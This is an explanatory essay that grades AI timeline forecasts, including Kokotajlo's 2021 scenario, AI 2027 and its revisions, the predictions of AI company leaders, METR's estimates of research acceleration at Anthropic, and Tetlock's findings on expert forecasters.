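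The story is least accurate about 2024. It wrongly predicts that hype will fade as chatbots run out of new users, that new factories will ease the chip shortage, and that Kamala Harris will win the presidency. It also has the United States and China fighting over chips, but the American export controls had begun in 2022. Kokotajlo did better on the size of the largest training run, which he put at about $5\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Grok-2, trained that year, used about $3\times10^{25}$.

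He predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about making them run longer before answering. This may be the scenario's most impressive prediction, since it describes the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in late 2024. He also expected AI to match expert players in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but it had already done so in 2022. In the scenario, training on such games produces the first good AI agents in 2025. The agents did arrive that year, but companies had trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead.

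In the story's 2026, AI assistants finally do serious work, investors pour in money, chips are scarce again, and economic growth is no faster than before. Those predictions have held up. The story's estimate that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots was too low. It also has AI propaganda splitting the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, each with its own AI. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda. He added that its effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, which would make the prediction impossible to score.

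### How others graded it

In February 2025, before the second scenario came out, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025) graded every claim Spicer could find for the first three years.

| Spicer's verdict | Claims for 2022 | Claims for 2023 | Claims for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
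| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(Spicer's post gets two of the three-year totals wrong, so the last column here comes from adding up his yearly figures.)

More than half the claims were right, which is very good for a story about a fast-moving field. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. Spicer also rated how hard each claim had been to make in 2021, and rated all the wrong ones as at least speculative, so Kokotajlo got none of the easy claims wrong. The claims about technology seemed more accurate than those about society.

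The grading is rough. Spicer spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who would soon publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Graders also disagreed about the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Spicer thought it was among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss because developers did train some bigger ones, and Kokotajlo agreed with Collier. The scenario gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and nobody has graded a comparable scenario from 2021 that could serve as a baseline.

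The published story also stops just before the boldest part of his forecast. In a comment added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said that his median date for AGI in 2021 had been about 2029. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over, and the "singularity" follows by 2029 at the latest. He wanted this on the record because readers who thought AGI was decades away were telling him that the story seemed about right. The good grades therefore apply to his predictions about the lead-up to AGI, and the date of his most important prediction hasn't arrived yet.

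### How *AI 2027* got its dates

*AI 2027* continues from where the first scenario stopped. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming early in 2027, its AI systems speed up AI research, and by the end of the year they are far more capable than people at everything. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. The dates came from a chain of three estimates.

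1. **The time horizon.** Start with METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and extend its growth.
2. **Automated coding.** Decide how long the horizon must be before AI can do all of a company's programming, and read off the date.
3. **Faster research.** Estimate how much automated programmers would speed up AI research, and how soon that would lead to automated researchers and then superintelligence.

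As in Hans Moravec's forecasts, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes. The authors thought, however, that the doublings might get shorter, because the step from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than the step from one day to two. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This changes the forecast completely. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

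$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10d.$$

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal attacked this part of the model in a long critique. One complaint was that with such a curve, the forecast hardly depends on how good AI is today. If automated coding is 12 doublings away, the curve reaches it in 32 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, automated coding would be 22 doublings away, but the curve would still reach it in 41 months. If every doubling took the same time, those ten extra doublings would add almost four years. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, that the authors had given little justification for it, and that a graph they had shared didn't show what their model produced.

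Lifland accepted several of the corrections, including the one about the graph, and he and his co-authors revised the model but kept accelerating growth. They argued that if AI is ever to do everything that people can, its horizon has to become unlimited at some date, which steady doubling never achieves. That is a reasonable argument for *some* acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the forecast depends on both. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded much of this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), writing that disagreement about the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different predictions, and that no one knows which horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

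### The year in the title

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added to the scenario in November 2025. The co-author Scott Alexander had subtitled his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, later than the December 2028 given by the model, which he distrusted because it was new and might contain mistakes. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to a post copied by Longterm Wiki.

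Many people saw only the title of AI 2027. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long objected to people swapping predicted dates for AGI, thought that choosing it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that the authors would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained beforehand. Kokotajlo later checked their internal vote on the name and found that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like".

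The title also gives the authors two ways to look right, though they didn't plan it that way. If automated coding arrives in 2027, people will credit the scenario, and if it arrives in 2029, the authors can point to their medians. An observer should decide in advance which to score. The medians are the better choice because they reflect what the authors believed about all the possible years, not just the most likely one.

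### Sixty-five percent of the predicted pace

Unlike the 2021 story, *AI 2027* contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted. The average was about 0.65.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
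|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, by the model's own central curve | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, by the curve in the shared graph | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |

The individual grades vary widely around the average. *AI 2027* predicted a gain of 13 percentage points on SWE-bench in a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were also too optimistic about that benchmark, but they badly underestimated revenue, which *AI 2027* got nearly right. For time horizons, the grade depends on which curve is used, because the published graph contained a mistake. Progress was a third slower than the curve readers saw predicted, but slightly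 faster than the model's own curve, which *AI 2027* hadn't shown the public in that form.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Using the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they consider this a worse guide.

If the whole scenario runs at 65% speed from April 2025, its events for the start of 2027 happen around the end of that year, and superintelligence comes in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The authors thought even these dates were a little early, because they expected spending on computing to grow more slowly. A scenario that runs at two thirds speed is still much closer to events than most forecasts of the period, so the grade is respectable for the description of 2025. But an error of a year and a half on superintelligence would be large for someone who had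 planned around the dates.

By July the authors had revised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the improvement may come from the August comparison leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which include the big miss on SWE-bench, and some older predictions about computing. Dropping stale items is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare.

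In some places, the scenario's descriptions held up better than its numbers. It describes AI assistants in mid-2025 that look good in advertisements but fail to win many users, while specialized coding agents begin to change programming, and both happened. The section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", which its authors consider very on-point. In the section on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them large amounts of computing power, but the authors found no sign of that.

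Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the grading misses the largest error. Data from inside two companies suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. The scenario's curve had reached months-long tasks by then, so Naam reckons it overstated real task lengths more than a hundredfold. The comparison isn't quite fair, since METR's tasks are tidier and METR times people who don't already know the project. *AI 2027* had warned about this gap, but expected it to be about tenfold at most. A hundredfold gap is almost seven doublings, or over two years at four months each. It doesn't change the scenario's grade for matching METR's chart, but it weakens the second step of the model, which converts a date on that chart into a date for automated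 coding.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and his co-authors keep publishing new median forecasts, so readers can follow how their views change. Since late 2025 they have mostly forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The "superhuman coder" they forecast earlier in 2025 was a slightly stronger version.

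| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

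The dates for the end of 2025 came from a new version of the calculation, the AI Futures Model. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, explains the April move back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon that automated coding would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

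A rough version of the calculation shows how much it depends on judgments like these. A working year is about 2,000 hours. Suppose the calculation starts from an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, the figure that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its respondents that spring. Three working years are then twelve doublings away, which would take 66 months at the old pace. One working year is a little over ten doublings away, which would take about 42 months at the new pace. Revising the required horizon and the pace therefore shortens the forecast by two years. Forty-two months from April 2026 is the autumn of 2029, still more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The assumption that growth will accelerate presumably accounts for most of the difference.

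In August the authors therefore added methods that don't need the time horizon. Their favorite uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If it is now $u_0$, automated coding needs $u^*$, and the excess doubles every $d$ months, then

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo guessed a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. He was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

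On November 5, less than three months after the forecast, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. That implies a speed-up due to AI of about $1 + 0.8\times0.9$, or 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. If METR is right, the penalty for that forecast is at least 0.92, and the forecasters underestimated the speed-up, although critics had accused them of expecting too much.

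Their newest update puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, because the AI must be good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

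The update relies heavily on one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that outsiders mostly cannot judge how convincing their data were. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano finding that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks people should have revised their dates months sooner, based on what the companies were already saying.

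These revisions went later and then earlier rather than drifting in one predictable direction, so they aren't a fault. Their speed is more worrying. Lifland's median moved two years later within about eight months, then about a year and a half earlier in three or four months. Someone who consulted the same careful people in January and in November 2026 would have made quite different plans each time.

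### What could explain the record

Inside knowledge can't explain the 2021 scenario, because Kokotajlo had none. But he recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found it helpful and about right, so a few well-informed people already shared its picture of the future. *AI 2027* lists experience at OpenAI among its sources, yet its dates proved too early in 2025, so what he learned there didn't obviously improve his timing. He has also said that most of the change in his views after 2021 came from public information.

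Kokotajlo got the order of developments right partly because he wrote the years in sequence, which led him to work out what companies would do with a model that predicts text well. He reasoned that they would turn it into a chatbot, then let it write notes to itself while it worked on a problem, then give it tools and let several copies check each other's work. This method was less reliable for dates, and he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He based part of the timing on Ajeya Cotra's estimates of growth in computing, which he adjusted for faster progress. Her report and his scenario therefore shared many inputs, but hers became known for a date that looks too late and his for being right. One reason is that his published claims reached only five years ahead, while her headline date was about three decades away.

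Kokotajlo's year-by-year reasoning also failed for his claims about society. His predictions about chip factories, propaganda and the fading of the hype were wrong, probably because there was no similar chain of obvious next steps to follow.

Much of the record could also come from a single correct belief. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected language models to keep improving as companies spent more on them, and to become useful products. That belief would have made many of the 19 correct claims likely together, so they count for far less than 19 separate successes. Still, few people believed it in such detail before ChatGPT. A reader asked whether his advantage lay in predicting well or in paying attention to the right things early. He answered that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to watch the right things while nobody else does, then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. If so, his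 advantage should have shrunk, since many more people watch language models now. The same reader found *AI 2027* rather ordinary by comparison.

As long as AI keeps advancing quickly, a skilled forecaster and one who just happened to expect fast progress will both look accurate. One scenario that looks good after five years can't show which kind of forecaster wrote it, especially when people singled it out after seeing how it turned out. The second scenario helps a little because readers knew who wrote it from the start, before they could judge its accuracy. Its forecasts were decent, but progress was slower than it predicted.

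A forecast with a date allows a better test. In November 2026 Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, who thinks full automation is more likely to come around 2040. Erdil gave a probability of about 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). With a figure of 60%, Kokotajlo would have a penalty of 0.16 if it happens, against 0.64 for Erdil. If it doesn't, Kokotajlo's penalty would be 0.36 and Erdil's 0.04.

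## AI company leaders and inside information

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario as an outsider. The people who run AI companies see unreleased models, training plans and sales figures that he could only guess at, so their forecasts ought to be better than his. Several have publicly predicted dates for AI breakthroughs, and some of those dates have passed.

### Their dates and what happened

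On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

Seven months later Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, charitably assumed that Amodei had meant Anthropic's own code, and still doubted that his forecast had come true. By then Amodei had more or less told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it had. Anthropic later put Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase at more than 80%, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. That figure fits Redwood's doubts better than Amodei's account.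 Even a true 90% would have meant less than it sounds, because Amodei said in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on January 6, 2025, that the first AI agents might start work that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. Strictly, a forecast that something might happen can't be proved wrong. But Newport recounts that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, soon said without hedging that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The agents of 2025 were mostly bad at such tasks.

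In 2022, Elon Musk expected AGI by 2029. In March 2024, when he was running his own AI company, xAI, he posted that in 2025 AI would probably be smarter than any single human. At Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. The 2022 forecast, which he made before founding xAI, may turn out to be the most accurate of the three.

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has been more cautious than Musk. He said in 2023 that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade, and in March 2025 that it would take five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. None of these dates has clearly failed, but the latest range ends before the one from 2025 begins. (Shane Legg, his co-founder, has stayed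 close to 2028 throughout.)

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was working part-time at Google in 2016 when he said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In June 2026 he called the forecast "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also misunderstood the job because he based his idea of it on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

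| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Missed in 2021; AI now helps radiologists read scans |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed on output |
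| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed; later over 80% at Anthropic |
| Amodei: a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years | March 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions. Those by Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei were wrong, and the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal was right. A website that collects the most publicized predictions probably makes company leaders look like worse forecasters than they are, but it is still notable that all four wrong predictions were too early.

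Amodei gave a probability for the fifth forecast in the table. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that a country of geniuses would arrive in two to four years, meaning models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. If we read this as 75% by March 2029, his penalty will be 0.06 if they arrive by then and 0.56 if they don't. A month earlier he had written that they would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". That is hard to reconcile with his statement to the Council that the technology could very well stop where it was.

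A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* compares this with an older remark by Amodei, who said in August 2023 that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person even after an hour's conversation. That came true more or less on time. But as the commenter points out, the two statements describe different things, so someone who remembers only that Amodei keeps saying "two or three years" can't tell whether he was right.

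### Late, or slow to spread?

Musk's forecast failed because the capability didn't arrive. Amodei's is harder to classify because it's unclear whose code he meant. If he meant Anthropic's, he was early by some months, perhaps more than a year. If he meant all programmers' code, he was forecasting adoption, and a demonstration inside one company could not have shown whether he was right. Hinton forecast a capability and then drew a conclusion about jobs from it. He says there are now about a hundred approved AI systems for interpreting scans, so the technology did come, but radiologists kept their jobs.

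Altman has since conceded that the whole field, including OpenAI, overestimated how fast the economy would adopt AI. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*, he had expected the world to change quickly after GPT-4's release in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He compared this to people who kept renting films from Blockbuster long after Netflix had begun mailing DVDs. He also admitted that he still copies messages between apps by hand, although OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could do much of it for him. If even he hasn't reorganized his own work, his knowledge of the next model is poor evidence of how soon other workplaces will reorganize.

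Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the industry has earned trust for predicting that AI would improve very fast, but not for predicting that it would transform the world. The leaders' records support this. Their companies' unpublished test results are evidence of what their models can do, but they have no comparable inside information about hospitals or offices.

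### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

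This ranking depends on which statements it includes. The superforecasters gave numerical answers to questions someone else had chosen, while leaders pick their own subjects in interviews and often leave the terms vague. Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's rule quite well if it was about Anthropic, since eighteen months from March 2025 is September 2026, but badly if it was about all code.

Musk is a harder case because, for a forecast longer than six months, Todd's rule can mean either that events take up to three times as long as the leader says or that they come up to a year late. Musk's March 2024 forecast had about 21 months to run. Adding a year moves the deadline to the end of 2026, and the forecast will fail within weeks unless people come to agree that today's models are smarter than any human. Tripling the time moves the deadline to the summer of 2029. Musk's forecast fits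 that version of the rule for now, but only because the version is so loose that almost any forecast would fit it.

The ranking also covers 18 months of very fast progress, when anyone who tended to predict early dates would have looked good. The car executives whose predictions Rodney Brooks collected in 2017 had inside information too, and none of their 18 forecasts due by the end of 2025 came true. If AI progress had been as slow as progress on driverless cars, the same ranking method would probably have put the company leaders last.

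Outsiders also did better in 2025 than Todd's ranking suggests. The AI Digest readers who forecast that year's benchmarks had no special access, yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* rates most of their median forecasts as pretty good. They badly underestimated revenue, but so did people who expected AI to advance much faster. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

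So Todd is probably right that company leaders predicted what AI could do over those 18 months more accurately than most people did. But their inside access may not be the reason, since habitual optimism would have produced the same result.

### What outsiders cannot see

METR's work at Anthropic gives the best measure so far of the gap between inside and public information. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

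KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

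METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Its estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast includes these scores and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about 23 months' worth of progress. An outsider who hadn't seen the secret scores but believed the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model would have expected about 20 months' worth, an underestimate of less than three months. An outsider who assumed that the old pace had continued would have expected 12 months' worth, an underestimate of almost a year. Most of that larger gap came from not believing, or not noticing, what the company had already made public.

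They had reasons for doubt. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times faster. Engineering is just part of the work, and researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistants can't supply. This reasoning is sensible, and timing may explain some of the difference from METR's figure, because METR found that AI's contribution was growing. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration either. He argues that the companies had been announcing it for months and that people should have listened.

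People with inside access can misjudge what they see. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. The company's progress had not sped up by anything close to that much. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers worked more slowly with an AI assistant but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

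Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

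Since October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR have had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

### Training compute

Forecasts like Ajeya Cotra's depend on how much computing goes into each model, which companies often keep secret. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of this figure had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. For comparison, $10^{26}$ operations is about three times what xAI used for Grok-2 in 2024.

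An overestimate of compute leads to an underestimate of everything else. If a model's total improvement is the product of more compute and better methods, then

$$\text{gain from methods}=\frac{\text{total gain}}{\text{gain from compute}}.$$

Suppose that matching a new model with the old methods would take 100 times the compute used to train the previous model. An outsider who believes the company used ten times as much compute will attribute the remaining factor of ten to better methods. If the company used only three times as much, its methods improved about 33-fold. The outsider will then expect progress to depend on building ever larger data centers, and will be surprised when it speeds up without them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

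Outsiders can still work out a good deal from public information. A comment on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that Anthropic would have about a gigawatt of Google's AI chips by late 2026, and estimates the size of model it could train with them. Such estimates indicate when a company will be able to try something, but not whether it will work.

### What insiders cannot see

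Google DeepMind's statements show how hard it is to interpret even a company's own data. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview released on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements may be true, since AI could contribute a lot and still only keep the lab on its old trend if other sources of progress are slowing down. The lab may also have changed its mind in six weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. An outsider who read only one of the statements would think the question was more settled than it is.

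Insiders also can't tell in advance what a better model will be able to do. OpenAI tracks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the abilities that appeared as the logarithm of perplexity fell. The models could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99 and reason usefully step by step at 0.91. He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which level.

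OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year before it upgraded to a model at about 0.76 and groundbreaking results began to arrive. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68. OpenAI can therefore estimate when it will reach that range, which outsiders can't, but the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that the company doesn't know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

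Perplexity isn't even a reliable guide to how capable a model is overall. Kaplan compared it with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| OpenAI model | Log perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well but differ widely in ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores below o1 and o3. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from further training after the model had learned to predict text, so someone at OpenAI who watched only the perplexity chart would have missed it.

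Insiders are better at forecasting their own companies' next steps. In the same talk in which he made the forecast about code, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach its next safety level that year. Two months later, in May 2025, the company applied that level's protections to a new model as a precaution. Amodei could see test results that the public couldn't, and he had a say in the decision. Neither advantage helps much in predicting a date several years away. He acknowledged the limits of inside knowledge when he told the audience that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. Even if Yudkowsky is right that a breakthrough's timing depends on the best knowledge in the field, the people with that knowledge may have it only a few months before everyone else.

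### What leaders gain from a date

Company leaders have reasons to name early dates. Pontus Wärnestål, a researcher at Halmstad University in Sweden, says in Realtid's *AI-forskaren* that attributing enormous future value to a product raises the company's valuation. An early date probably also helps with hiring, since ambitious researchers want to work where the breakthrough will happen. Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that independent people who warned that AGI was close gave the companies free publicity.

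But money doesn't explain everything that leaders say. Anthropic published its August report about three months before it first sold shares to the public, when faster progress would have impressed investors, yet the public version was more cautious than the private one. One possible reason is that a high figure strengthens the case for regulation and brings a company closer to thresholds in its own safety policy. Anthropic may also have been unsure, since the true figure was so close to two. Early dates can also help a leader who wants new rules, because they make the rules seem urgent. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and the case for doing so is much weaker if powerful AI is decades away.

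Lawsuits can also give company leaders a reason to overstate or understate AI progress. Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so Musk argued in his complaint that GPT-4 was already AGI. OpenAI had an equally strong interest in denying it. Two weeks later Musk made the post about AI becoming smarter than any single human the next year. The definitions differ, so he didn't strictly contradict himself, but the complaint is better evidence of what he needed to argue than of what he expected.

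A leader's motive makes a forecast less informative, though not necessarily false, because the leader might have said the same thing whatever the company's data showed. Suppose a chief executive would say "AGI is close" 90% of the time if the company's internal results supported the claim and 80% of the time if they didn't. A listener who initially saw a 20% chance that the results supported it should then raise that estimate only to about 22%. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Google gained little by reporting that AI had not sped up its research, and Altman had nothing obvious to gain from admitting that OpenAI had been wrong about the economy, although he added that a slower change would be a smoother one.

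## Why confident forecasters get the audience

Company leaders get attention for their AI forecasts partly because of their jobs. But many people who run no company and have no inside information also have large audiences. Research on politics, finance and guessing games suggests that audiences often pick the most confident forecasters rather than the most accurate, so a newcomer may not find the best forecasters by following the crowd.

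### Philip Tetlock's political experts

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and he kept scoring them for almost twenty years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, counts 82,361 predictions by 284 people, while Cato Unbound gives about 28,000. Begley's figure is about three times as large, probably because it includes each of the three outcomes separately.

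The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. When experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton).

Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, such as free markets or environmental collapse. "Foxes" draw on many ideas and keep adding qualifications. Foxes were more accurate. Experts' style of thinking mattered far more to their accuracy than their particular views did, according to "Quantifying the Unquantifiable," the opening chapter of Tetlock's book.

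Famous experts did worse than obscure ones. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) overstates this when it calls fame the one consistent difference between good and bad forecasters, since Tetlock told Begley that only the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs separated the two. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also reports only a modest correlation, 0.28, between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight. That is about 8% of the variation ($0.28^2$), so plenty of well-known experts probably reasoned carefully.

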